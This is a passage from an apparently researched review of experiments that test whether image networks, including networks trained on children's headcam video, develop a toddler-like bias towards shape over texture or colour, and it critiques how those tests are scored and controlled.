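Toddlers who learn to attend to shape also begin to learn nouns faster. In a third experiment, Feinman and Lake looked for the same relationship in a CNN trained on a mixed vocabulary of 36 names for shapes, 12 for colours and 12 for textures. Training gave shape names 60% of the weight, in line with the proportions in early vocabularies. The researchers counted a shape name as learned once the network labelled at least 80% of its training examples correctly. They divided early training into ten "sessions" and repeated the process with 20 networks.

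Within a network, sessions with larger gains in shape choices tended to have larger gains in vocabulary. The average correlation was 0.53, compared with 0.75 for the eight children in Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith's study. Across the 20 networks, those whose shape choices increased most also tended to learn the most names (a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.81 across the children).

The similarity is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the bias caused the faster learning. The network's vocabulary consisted of shape names, so anything that made its hidden layer better at distinguishing shapes would have raised both measures. A stronger test would give one network a shape bias and another a colour bias, then compare how quickly they learned the same new names. Feinman and Lake propose a similar test, which is to train large image-recognition networks on shape first and see whether they then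 learn more efficiently.

### Changing the mix of words

Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, varied the vocabulary. Their learner was a program that used a CNN for vision and moved around a simulated room containing two objects. It received one word, such as "pencil" or "blue", and earned 10 points for bumping into the right object or lost 10 for bumping into the wrong one.

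Alongside ordinary words, the agent learned "dax", which was always paired with a black pencil. Black objects and pencils did not appear in any other context, so the word could have referred to either the colour or the shape. In the test, the agent had to choose between, for example, a blue pencil and a black fork.

Agents that had otherwise learned only eight colour words showed a strong colour bias. Those that had learned eight colour words and eight shape words also showed a colour bias. Hill and colleagues attribute this to pixel values giving colour directly, whereas the network has to work out shape. A notable shape bias appeared only in agents that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words. This condition changed both the number of shape words and their share, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The published curves average only the best five of 16 training runs.

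The same architecture developed opposite biases depending on what it had to name. Hill and colleagues use this result to reinterpret Ritter and colleagues' finding that CNNs trained on ImageNet prefer shape to colour. ImageNet has many more categories defined by shape than by colour, so the preference may come from the labels rather than the network's design.

The same agents provide some evidence that early words make later ones easier to learn. An agent that knew 20 words learned new ones faster than an agent that knew two. Both had already learned to see and move around the room, so the advantage probably came from knowing more words, though not necessarily from a shape bias.

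### How much the experimenters supplied

These experiments show that names organised by shape are enough to teach some networks a preference for shape in new objects. But the networks had an easier task than a toddler does. In Feinman and Lake's first two experiments, every name predicted shape perfectly, and all members of a category were the same polygon. A toddler has to find what a kitchen chair and an armchair have in common while seeing them from different sides in a cluttered room. Colunga and Smith's networks coped with exceptions in the vocabulary, but they were given each object's shape directly. None of these studies combines a child's uneven vocabulary with realistic pictures of the objects it names.

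The evidence is especially weak on texture, which matters because the puzzle is why image networks rely on it. Feinman and Lake put texture in a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue, because when they painted it onto the objects, the untrained network already preferred shape. With the separate channel, the untrained CNN chose the texture match only 20% of the time. Training therefore had to overcome a mild preference for colour rather than the strong texture bias of a network trained on ImageNet. Hill and colleagues' test did not involve texture.

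Unlike the child's test, Feinman and Lake's second-order test involves no new name. Like the triplet test, it compares the network's internal responses. Colunga and Smith tested their networks in the same way, and Kemp and colleagues object that things can be similar without belonging to the same category. A network whose internal responses always emphasise shape has learned something that would help it extend names correctly, but this is a weaker achievement than learning that names in particular go with shape.

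The experiments also cannot show that names are necessary. Feinman and Lake's untrained networks are only a baseline for the architecture and do not correspond to the toddlers' no-name condition. Some networks trained without labels also favour shape on some tests.

### Newer and harder tests

Small language models apparently failed to learn the general rule in Cacioli's (2026) *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*. Cacioli trained them to predict the next word in sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". Here "mundi" stands for a shape and always goes with "blicket", while the words for colour and texture vary. After training on 32 such categories, the models always preferred the correct shape word for a familiar noun to an incorrect one. For new nouns they scored between 51% and 52%, where guessing would give 50%.

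This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second-order test requires the model to choose which of two shape words goes with a noun it has never seen. Even a child who knows that names go with shape could not do that without first seeing one of the objects, whereas Feinman and Lake's test begins with an exemplar. Another of Cacioli's tests is more informative. Some models learned a mixed vocabulary in which certain nouns went with texture instead of shape. They answered at least 98% of questions about those nouns correctly when the wording of the sentence indicated which property to give, but no more than 24% when only the noun did. They seem to have learned sentence patterns rather than which nouns go with which property.

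Commercial-scale models can do something closer to the child's task, because they can generalise from examples in a prompt without further training. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, tested three models that process both images and text. The models generally had some bias towards shape over colour, and it tended to be stronger when the examples were pictures. However, their training data are nothing like a toddler's vocabulary, so the result doesn't show what a network can learn from one.

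*Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) compared children with an 18-layer CNN. Twenty-four children aged five to seven saw six pairs of pictures of invented creatures and heard names for one, three or all six pairs. They then picked out the members of the category from 12 new pictures. When the pairs made the relevant feature easy to spot and only one pair had a label, children scored 100% on categories defined by shape, while the CNN scored 53%, barely better than guessing. With all six pairs labelled, the CNN reached 80%. It did much better on categories defined by size, scoring 91% with a single labelled pair, while the children scored 69%.

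The network even had an advantage, because its training procedure indicated whether the two pictures in an unlabelled pair belonged to the same category, while the experimenter only told the children to look at them. But the children had spent years learning names, and the task covered one new category at a time, so it measured how quickly each learner could find a relevant shape. It didn't test whether learning a whole vocabulary would produce a shape bias. Qiu and Leong's results suggest that shape can be the hardest of these features for a CNN to learn from a few pictures, even when the label depends on it.

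## Why do different tests of the same network disagree?

Tartaglini and colleagues gave the same ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 the triplet test with different sets of pictures. It chose by shape in only 2% of trials with one set and in slightly more than half with another. Changing the test pictures alone can therefore move a score by about 50 percentage points, so anyone who wants to show that childlike training produces a shape bias has to separate the effect of the training from that of the pictures.

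### Fading out the background

In Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict pictures, the texture covers the background as well as the object, which makes the outline harder to see. In the dax task, the texture covers only the object. Tartaglini and colleagues suspected that the textured background made texture unusually prominent, so they covered it with a white mask at six levels of opacity, from 0 (the original picture) to 1 (the textured object on plain white). They used 33,600 triplets at each level.

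The networks differed in design and training. ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 learned from ImageNet's labels. Another ResNet-50 learned without labels by a method called DINO, and CLIP learned to match 400 million pictures with their captions. The researchers also included a network trained on a child's headcam video. For comparison, they ran ten untrained copies each of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, with random weights.

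| Network | Original pictures | Object on white |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | 2% shape choices | slightly above 50% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | strong texture bias | 70–80% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | strong texture bias | 70–80% |
| ResNet-50, trained with DINO | weak shape bias | nearly 100% |
| ResNet-50, untrained | weak shape bias | fairly strong shape bias |

The background explains more of this change than the scoring method does. The researchers ran the networks trained with labels through Geirhos and colleagues' classification procedure, using the same faded backgrounds, and found a very similar pattern. On the original pictures, ResNet-50 looked more texture-biased in the triplet test than in the cue-conflict test, with 2% shape choices against 22%.

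Networks do not always choose by shape when the background is white, however. Geirhos and colleagues and Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, had also filled silhouettes with textures, and both teams found that texture had more influence. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, shape played some role for artefacts but little or none for animals. Tartaglini and colleagues point out that these teams took the fillings from pictures of other objects. Such a filling removes the original object's internal details and can add recognisable parts of the other object, so the network may be responding to more than texture.

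In their next experiment, Tartaglini and colleagues kept the white background and varied the size and position of the objects. When all three objects were in the centre and a fifth of their original size, every network chose by shape in 90% to 100% of trials. At full size, the networks did so in 60% to 100% of trials, and the ResNet-50 trained with labels fell furthest. The decline may have occurred because larger objects show more texture, in more detail. When the researchers placed each object at random, the networks differed more from one another, but all of them still chose by shape in more than 50% of trials at every size.

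The last experiment came closest to the dax task, because neither the shapes nor the textures belonged to categories the networks had learned. The researchers combined 16 simple shapes with 16 textures to make 256 objects. Each object has 15 shape matches (the same shape in another texture) and 15 texture matches (another shape in the same texture), which gives 256 × 15 × 15 = 57,600 possible triplets. The networks chose by shape less often overall than they did with familiar objects. With the smallest objects in the centre, every network still had a shape bias, but with the largest, some had a texture bias. The DINO network instead chose by shape more often as the objects grew, and the researchers could not explain why.

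### What an untrained network scores

In tests with familiar objects on a white background, the untrained ResNet-50 chose by shape more often than the one trained on ImageNet, probably because the anchor and the shape match overlapped exactly.

Suppose each picture has 100 pixels and the object covers 30 of them on a white background. The shape match covers the same 30 pixels as the anchor, so the two pictures can differ in at most 30 pixels. The texture match has a different outline, which we can suppose shares 15 pixels with the anchor's. Then 15 pixels change from texture to white, another 15 change from white to texture, and the 15 shared pixels also differ wherever the patterns don't line up, so up to 45 pixels differ. Random weights transform the pixel values arbitrarily, but they still tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the network picks the shape match without having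 learned anything.

Random placement removes this exact overlap. Tartaglini and colleagues take the scores above 50% in that condition as evidence that overlap did not drive the preference for shape. That is reasonable for the trained networks, but even an untrained network can use other clues, such as area. A silhouette keeps its area when it moves, and the outlines of everyday objects differ a good deal in area. The untrained ResNet-50 scored close to 50% at every size only with the new shapes in random places. In that condition the trained ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and CLIP all made more shape choices than their untrained counterparts, which is the best evidence in these experiments that training had made them more sensitive to shape.

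Interpreting a trained network's score requires an untrained network of the same design, tested on the same pictures. Training on ImageNet apparently lowered ResNet-50's share of shape choices for familiar objects on a white background, although the share was still slightly above 50% afterwards. The same training raised the share for new shapes in random places. A score of 75% could therefore represent a large gain, no change or a loss, depending on the network's score before training. That earlier score also varies with the architecture. On the original pictures, the untrained ResNet-50 leaned towards shape and the untrained ViT-B/16 towards texture.

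### More networks, and an estimate for toddlers

In *Do vision models perceive objects like toddlers?*, Aubret and colleagues (2025) repeated the triplet test with more than twenty networks. For familiar objects, they took ten examples from each of 16 categories and filled their outlines with 16 textures. The best networks reached the researchers' estimate of a three-year-old's shape bias.

That estimate is rough because no toddlers took this test. Aubret and colleagues took the children's figure from Diesendruck and Bloom's experiments and assumed that children would do as well with the new pictures. Guessing would have given 33% shape choices in the children's test, which offered three objects, but 50% in the networks' test, which offered two. The same percentage therefore indicates a weaker preference in a network than in a child.

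The researchers adjusted the scores for new shapes because an untrained ResNet-50 made fewer shape choices with them than with familiar objects. Every shape is new to an untrained network, so they concluded that the new set was less likely to produce shape matches. The untrained network's score was 1.334 times as high on the familiar set, so they multiplied every network's score on the new set by 1.334. After this correction, the network Noisy-Student matched the toddler estimate and SWSL exceeded it.

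The reasoning behind the correction is sound, but multiplication is a poor way to apply it. A network that chose at random would score 50% before the correction and 67% after it, which looks like a shape bias. Any network with more than 75% shape choices would score above 100%. Aubret and colleagues call the correction naive. Their finding that some networks come close to toddlers on new shapes depends heavily on the correction, but their finding for familiar objects does not.

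The comparison also included DINOv2, a later and stronger method in the same family as DINO. DINOv2 learns from pictures without labels or captions, but its shape bias on familiar objects was similar to that of networks trained with labels or captions. Aubret and colleagues conclude that we should not overestimate the role of language in producing the bias. That seems right for the preference that a triplet test measures, but it is less clear for the child's rule about names, which the toddlers in the no-name group did not acquire.

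We also can't infer the effect of a child's visual input from DINOv2, because networks like it learn from far more varied pictures than a toddler sees. Three networks trained on first-person and robotics video, which is somewhat closer to a child's view, did poorly on all the tests.

The researchers also tested caricatures, simplified objects that toddlers usually recognise before they develop a shape bias in naming. For each realistic picture, they checked whether a network's embedding was closer to that of a caricature of the same kind of object than to that of a different kind. Several kinds of network reached the estimated level of two-year-olds. In a harder version with eight options, networks that did better with caricatures tended to have a stronger shape bias (correlation 0.68). But Noisy-Student had a strong shape bias despite doing relatively poorly with caricatures, so recognising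 caricatures well does not seem to be strictly necessary for a network to have a shape bias.

### Weaknesses of the cue-conflict score

The cue-conflict score is a ratio. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, object that it can therefore rise either because a network has become better at recognising shape or merely because it has become worse at recognising texture. Suppose a network gives 30 shape answers and 50 texture answers, for a score of 37.5%. If further training cuts the texture answers to 10 but leaves the shape answers at 30, the score doubles to 75%.

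The cue-conflict score leaves out trials on which a network names neither the shape nor the texture. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) gave three-dimensional models the textures of other objects and rendered them from many viewpoints, producing 120,000 images. When the images contained no shading or other depth cues, five leading networks gave the shape category on 35% of trials and the texture category on 27%. Their score would be 35 / (35 + 27), or about 56%, a mild shape bias, even though they recognised the shape in only about a third of the images. People named the shape correctly on 87% of trials when asked for it, and the texture on 56% when asked for that. The tasks were not identical, since nobody told the networks which cue to use, but the networks' shape and texture answers together covered only 62% of trials, less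 than people's shape answers alone.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add three objections to how Geirhos and colleagues made and used their images. First, the "texture" also carries colour and fragments of the second object's outline, so a texture answer may partly be a response to shape. Second, a CNN collects evidence from the whole picture, and repainting the background makes most of the picture support the texture category. Third, the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Tartaglini and colleagues had raised the same possibility. It is plausible, but Burgert and colleagues did not repeat the cue-conflict test with written answers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

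The researchers weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell, instead of making cues compete. They showed 50 photographs from each of 16 categories to networks and to 20 people, who chose from written category names. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares. A 3 by 3 grid mainly disturbs the overall shape, while a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up local shapes, such as an ear or a handle. To weaken texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine patterns but largely preserves edges. The table shows the accuracy of the networks and the people as a share of their own accuracy on the original photographs.

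| Who classified the pictures | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy under the 6 by 6 shuffle than under the smoothing, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The figures do not quite support the claim about texture bias. By their own measurements, this type of smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while the shuffle left only 18% of the shape, so the two treatments were not equally severe. With smoothing, ResNet-50 also lost about 20% of its accuracy while people lost about 2%, so the network still depended on texture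 much more than people did.

The two kinds of test can disagree without either being wrong. A network may use mostly local shape in ordinary photographs and still classify a picture by texture when it is covered in elephant skin. Burgert and colleagues distinguish relying on a cue from preferring it when cues conflict. The change in ResNet-50's results with modern training is less ambiguous, because the architecture stayed the same and the share of accuracy that survived the 6 by 6 shuffle rose from 28% to 62%. However, Burgert and colleagues caution that some modern training methods alter pictures in ways that resemble the shuffle, so the network may have been trained on similar damage.

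### Pieces of the outline or the whole shape?

A network can choose the shape match by detecting pointed ears, without registering where the ears are relative to the legs and tail. Researchers call the overall arrangement of an object's parts its configural shape. None of the scores above directly measures a network's sensitivity to it.

Baker and colleagues tested this in 2018 by rearranging the parts of silhouettes. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels. When the researchers made the edges of intact silhouettes jagged, people had no difficulty, but the networks failed. These networks evidently used short stretches of outline and made little use of the overall shape.

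Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested a subtler change in 2022. They cut silhouettes of animals across the middle, flipped one half horizontally and rejoined the halves so that the outline remained continuous. They called the results "Frankensteins", according to York University, where Elder works. Most of the local outline survives, but an animal's head may be above its tail. The change made recognition harder for people and had little effect on the networks. According to AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022), changes to training and architecture meant to make networks more like brains did not help, and Elder speculated that networks would have to learn a wider range of tasks than naming categories.

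Aubret and colleagues tested their larger collection of networks on the same pictures. They measured how much less often each network matched a Frankenstein to the right animal than it matched an ordinary silhouette. For most networks the difference was close to zero. BagNet-9, the modified ResNet-50, can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, so it cannot register how the parts are arranged. Only networks trained on very large image collections with loose labels, such as hashtags or captions, were clearly more sensitive to the arrangement than BagNet-9. Every network was less sensitive than the researchers estimated adults to be. Networks with a stronger shape bias tended to be somewhat more sensitive, but even the best of them seemed to rely largely on local pieces.

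Doshi and colleagues criticise the Frankenstein test because flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and because plain silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement. For their alternative, which works like an anagram, they used an image generator to make 16 square pieces that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so a network must use the arrangement to identify the animal. A pair counts as correct only if the network classifies both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed for 1 pair in 81, or about 1.2%.

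Scores varied widely among the 86 networks tested. ResNet-50 solved 17% of the pairs. A ViT-B/16 trained with labels solved 24%. SigLIP, a network of the same design trained on pictures with text, solved 78%, though the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet. A DINOv2 network solved 61%, and the best networks approached human performance. BagNets solved 1% to 6%, so clues at the seams between pieces cannot explain the high scores.

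To investigate how DINOv2 did it, Doshi and colleagues also restricted which patches could exchange information at different stages of processing. The score fell sharply when each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away, especially when the restriction was in the middle layers, but hardly changed when each could draw only on more distant patches. The network was evidently relating distant parts of the picture to one another.

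Cue-conflict scores predicted success on the anagrams only loosely, accounting for about 41% of the variation across the 86 networks. Geirhos and colleagues' method of training on repainted photographs raised cue-conflict scores substantially but had little or no effect on anagram scores. Adversarial training, in which a network trains on pictures with small changes designed to mislead it, had the same result. Both methods may teach a network to ignore texture without teaching it much about how parts are arranged.

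DINOv2 may do well with the anagrams but poorly with the Frankensteins because it can use the arrangement of parts but does not need to when the parts are informative enough. A flipped silhouette still has a recognisable head or set of legs. In an anagram, the pieces fit both answers equally well, so only their arrangement shows which is right. People appear to take the arrangement into account in both cases.

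Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a still larger comparison in *iScience* in September 2026. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that they compared people with more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were solid black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur without an outline. Another version filled the picture with many small copies of an object, which kept its internal details but removed the large outline. No network matched the human pattern across all the conditions, and people did better than the networks whenever only the silhouette was available. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that one of the stranger errors was to label cats as a "crossword puzzle".

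With this many networks tested, the gap is unlikely to be a quirk of one design. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, presents it as a structural problem that more data or larger networks would not solve. Comparing existing networks cannot establish that, because it shows only what their particular training produced. Unfamiliar pictures may also explain part of the gap, as in Geirhos and colleagues' silhouette test. Other evidence suggests that scale helps. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested how well models recognize objects from fragments of their outlines. Most models did far worse than people, but larger models did better, and GPT-4o came close to human performance.

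### What a convincing test should include

An experiment on childlike input needs at least two controls. One is an untrained network of the same design, so that a shape preference caused by overlapping pixels is not mistaken for learning. The other is a network with the same design and training method, trained on ordinary pictures, because DINO's results show that a method can produce a strong shape preference without childlike data. Repeating the training from different starting weights would show how much of a difference between networks could be due to chance.

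The test objects should have new shapes and new textures and vary in size and position, and the texture should not extend into the background. If the network answers by choosing a category, researchers should publish how often it chose the shape's category and how often the texture's, as well as the ratio. A claim that the network perceives whole shapes needs a separate test that rearranges the parts of an object, as the anagrams do.

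To compare a network with toddlers, researchers would have to give both the same pictures and the same number of options. They would also have to compare the network's choices with and without a new name, which none of these tests did.

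## Do networks trained on a child's headcam video generalise by shape?

A network trained on one child's headcam video showed a shape bias when the test objects stood on plain white, and a texture bias when the texture filled the whole picture. It is unclear whether the child's view contributed to the shape bias, because the experiment lacked controls to separate the effect of the video from the effects of the network's design and training method. Many networks have now been trained on this kind of video and recognise objects fairly well, but very few experiments have tested them directly for a shape bias.

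### What the cameras recorded

Most of this research uses SAYCam, a collection of recordings from cameras that three young children, known as S, A and Y, wore on their heads for one or two hours a week. The children wore them indoors and outdoors, and nobody told them what to do. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) count 194 hours from S (aged 6 to 30 months), 141 hours from A (8 to 31 months) and 137 hours from Y (7 to 24 months). The total is 472 hours, though published totals range from 415 to about 500.

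BabyView is newer and larger, with higher resolution and motion sensors. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) gives its size as 863 hours, from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months, while *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) gave 493 hours. The collection probably grew between the two papers, since *BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an ongoing effort.

Both collections cover the months in which children usually begin to extend names by shape. But a headcam misses much of what a child could use to learn about shape. SAYCam's pictures are only 640 by 480 pixels and are often blurred by movement or too dark. The camera also records where the head points, which is not always where the eyes look. Above all, it does not record touch, which gives children good information about the shape of objects they hold. Children also decide what to pick up and look at next, whereas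 a network trained on the recording gets only the views that were recorded.

### Learning from the video without labels

Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, were the first to train networks on SAYCam one child at a time. They cut each child's video into 288-second episodes and trained a small CNN to predict which episode a frame came from. By their count, S's recordings total 221 hours, which gives about 2,760 episodes. The idea is that the pixels change from moment to moment while the things in the scene mostly stay the same, so a network that ignores the fast changes may learn to represent the things.

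The researchers trained linear probes on the networks' embeddings to find out what the networks had learned. One probe sorted frames from S's own video into 26 categories, such as cat, chair and car. Another sorted pictures of toys into 12 categories, and a harder version of that test used toys the probe had not been trained on. The networks did well on both tasks and sometimes beat a network trained on ImageNet. Networks trained on A's or Y's video also did well on frames from S's video. On ImageNet's own 1,000 categories, the network trained on S's video reached 20.9% accuracy, compared with 1.2% for an untrained network.

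None of this required the networks to rely on shape. A carpet or a patterned sofa could identify a five-minute episode as well as any object's outline could. When the researchers mapped which parts of a picture had led the probe to answer "cat", the area usually extended well beyond the cat, which suggests that the surroundings contributed. The training also randomly distorted the colours of the frames and turned some of them grey, which makes colour a less reliable clue. No child experiences this, and Orhan and colleagues call it unrealistic, although they found that it improved accuracy only slightly.

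Orhan and Lake later trained larger networks with newer methods and compared different training material while keeping everything else the same. Each network in the table is a ViT-B/14, a vision transformer, and all but the untrained one learned without labels by the DINO method. Each score is an average over nine tests of recognising objects and places and of marking out objects in a picture. It is given as a percentage of the score of the same network trained on all of ImageNet.

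| Training material | Average score |
|---|---|
| All three SAYCam children | 70.2% |
| Child S | 69.7% |
| Child A | 66.5% |
| Child Y | 64.5% |
| Headcam video from adults, 200 hours | 65.6% |
| Short YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5% |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7% |
| None (untrained) | 18.6% |

A single child's video was therefore enough to teach a network a good deal about objects, but headcam video from adults worked almost as well, and YouTube clips worked slightly better. These averages show no special benefit from the child's viewpoint. Orhan and Lake point out that broad averages could hide finer differences, and a shape bias could be one of them.

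Their other observations give mixed hints about shape. Compared with the network trained on ImageNet, the one trained on S's video responded less to the object in a picture and more to the background and to simple features such as contours. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same weakness, so the cause may be a lack of variety in the training data rather than anything particular to a child's experience. The pictures whose embeddings were closest to that of a thatched roof showed rolls of hay, which have a similar texture. Other matches shared an overall shape, and often the pictures showed related things.

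They also trained a different kind of network on S's video to fill in the bottom half of a picture from the top half. It usually continued an object's colour, texture and rough outline correctly, but it could not produce plausible legs for a dog. It seems to have learned the rough form of objects from the video better than the details of their parts. A network trained on ImageNet did much better with the details.

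### Shape against texture on a white background

Tartaglini and colleagues gave the triplet test to a ResNeXt-50, a CNN related to ResNet-50, trained on S's video with the episode method. They chose this network because the recordings come from the age and surroundings in which English-speaking children acquire the shape bias.

The network had a strong texture bias on the original cue-conflict pictures, where the texture also covers the background. It chose by shape more often as the researchers faded the background to white. With the background gone, it chose by shape in 70% to 80% of trials, about as often as the vision transformers and much more often than the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels.

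The two CNNs differed in architecture, use of labels and image augmentation as well as in training data, so the child's video may not explain the difference in their results. The ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with DINO scored nearly 100%, so ordinary photographs can produce a stronger shape preference than the headcam video did.

A more important gap is that Tartaglini and colleagues tested untrained versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, but not of ResNeXt-50. The untrained ResNet-50 already favoured shape on a white background. If an untrained ResNeXt-50 does too, training on S's video may have raised the network's share of shape choices, lowered it or left it about the same.

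When familiar objects were in random places, the headcam network still chose by shape more than half the time. The best evidence that training increases sensitivity to shape came from comparing trained networks with their untrained counterparts on new shapes in random places, but the headcam network had no untrained counterpart.

The attentional learning account is about extending names, and no trial in this test involved a name, so even a well-controlled score of 70% or 80% would not contradict it.

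### Cue-conflict scores of 19% to 41%

The other direct evidence comes from Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*. They mainly studied training on video blurred and greyed to mimic an infant's vision, but for comparison they also trained networks on S's video in the conventional way. They used two methods of learning without labels, DINO and SimCLR, each with a ResNet and a ViT. SimCLR matches two altered versions of each picture and pushes the embeddings of different pictures apart.

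After training each network, the researchers fitted a linear probe to it, using ImageNet photographs from 15 categories that also occur in S's video. They then tested the networks on new photographs from those categories, and on silhouettes and cue-conflict pictures from Geirhos and colleagues. Each result is the average of three training runs.

| Network | Photographs, correct | Silhouettes, correct | Reported shape bias |
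|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ViT | 63.2% | 41.1% | 19.8% |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 75.2% | 54.4% | 41.1% |
| DINO, ViT | 68.0% | 51.1% | 19.1% |
| DINO, ResNet | 74.9% | 46.7% | 19.3% |

The last column is not clear evidence of a texture bias, even though all four scores are below 50%. The usual method divides by the number of shape and texture answers the network itself gave. Cai and colleagues instead divided by the number of pictures for which any of three networks (the conventional one and two others trained on degraded video) gave a shape or texture answer.

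Suppose a network sees 100 pictures and gives 30 shape answers, 20 texture answers and 50 others. Its usual score is 30 / (30 + 20), or 60%, a mild shape bias. If one or both of the other networks give a shape or texture answer for 30 of the 50 remaining pictures, the denominator rises to 80 and the score falls to 30 / 80, or 37.5%, although the network's answers have not changed. A score below 50% is therefore compatible with a shape bias, a texture bias or neither. To tell which, we would also need the number of texture answers. For the same reason, these figures are not comparable with the 22.1% that Geirhos and colleagues found for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

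The test was also small. Only three of the 16 cue-conflict categories matched S's video, apparently car, cat and chair. The silhouettes covered the same three categories, and the reported accuracies are consistent with three runs on about 30 silhouettes. If so, one silhouette would change the accuracy of a single run by more than three percentage points. An accuracy of 41% is also not far above the 33% that a network could score by giving the same answer to every silhouette. One of the comparison networks scored exactly 33% in all its runs.

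Another difficulty is that the probe learned from ImageNet photographs. It could use any information in the embeddings that helped separate the 15 categories, so a texture answer might reflect the information the probe used rather than what dominated the embeddings. The triplet test avoids this problem because it has no probe.

One comparison in the table holds up fairly well against these objections. All four networks learned from the same 35,000 or so frames, yet the SimCLR ResNet scored roughly twice as high as the others. The denominators differed somewhat, so the exact ratio means little, but a gap this large suggests that networks trained on the same video can behave quite differently depending on their architecture and training method. The table doesn't include a network of the same kind trained on ordinary photographs or on adults' video.

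### Learning from moving pictures

The networks described so far processed one frame at a time. Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, instead trained a large vision transformer on clips of S's video, each with 16 frames and lasting about 4.3 seconds. The training program hid 90% of each clip, in small blocks spanning two frames, and the network had to predict the missing pixels from the rest. Keeping track of how things move helps with this task. For comparison, the researchers trained the same architecture on single frames from the same video, with 80% of each frame hidden.

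They then trained both networks further on 2% of ImageNet's training photographs, about 25 per category, and tested them on ordinary and altered pictures. The clip-trained network was 69% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, against 57% for the other network. It also led by 12 percentage points on pictures repainted in another style, 9 on sketches and 4 on silhouettes. Orhan and colleagues suggest that the clip-trained network may be more sensitive to shape and less sensitive to texture than the other.

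The leads on repainted pictures and sketches fit that suggestion, because they were larger than the average lead of 4 points over all 17 kinds of altered picture. The silhouette figure adds little, since silhouettes contain no texture and the lead there was no larger than average. A network that is simply better at recognising objects would also do better on many altered pictures. None of these figures comes from a test that sets shape against texture and counts how often the network answers by each.

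The researchers acknowledge that the different proportions of hidden material could explain part of the gap. The final adjustment also changed weights throughout the network, so the results reflect some learning from labelled photographs as well as from the child's video. Both networks learned from S, so comparing them tests the value of motion. Testing the value of a child's view would require a third network trained on clips from another source.

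### Colour, size and texture

Training on a child's video might push a network towards shape indirectly, by making its embeddings less informative about surfaces. Batsell, Tsutsui and Wen (2025) provide some evidence on this in *Benchmarking Attribute Discrimination in Infant-Scale Vision-Language Models*. They generated 7,236 pictures of 67 kinds of everyday object on a white background, independently varying colour (nine options), size (three) and texture (smooth or bumpy).

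In the purely visual test, the researchers averaged the embeddings of, say, all the green balls except one. They did the same for balls of other colours, and checked whether the ball they had left out was closest to the green average. Networks trained on SAYCam did poorly with colour. They did better than the other networks with size, which here meant how much of the picture the object filled. All the networks did about equally well with texture.

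Unlike the direct tests of shape, this study included two networks with the same architecture (ResNeXt-50) and training method (DINO, without labels), one trained on SAYCam and the other on ImageNet. The ImageNet network distinguished colours much better, probably because of its training data, though the two datasets differ in amount and variety as well as viewpoint.

The texture result matters most for the shape bias. If headcam video had made networks insensitive to texture, the network trained on it should have been worse than the others at telling smooth objects from bumpy ones, and it was not. Its weakness with colour could make it look shape-biased in a test that opposes shape to colour, as some earlier experiments did, without reducing any preference for texture over shape. However, Batsell and colleagues tested only two textures. They also compared only objects of the same kind, so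 they did not measure how much weight the embeddings give to shape.

### Adding words and separating objects

Most of the networks above were trained without what people said to the child. An exception is Child's View for Contrastive Learning (CVCL), which Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained on frames of S's video and transcripts of what adults were saying at the time. The transcripts name some of the things in the frames. Training makes the embedding of each frame similar to the embedding of the words that accompanied it and different from the embeddings of other words.

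That makes CVCL a promising candidate for a shape test. CVCL and a network trained on the same video without speech would roughly correspond to the toddlers who played with same-shaped objects with and without hearing their names. Batsell and colleagues included such a pair, and both networks were poor at colour, so the words had not helped CVCL with colour. It matched colour words to pictures no better than chance, even though red, blue, green and yellow are all frequent in the transcripts. Training a network with a word for a property evidently does not guarantee that it will learn to pick out that property.

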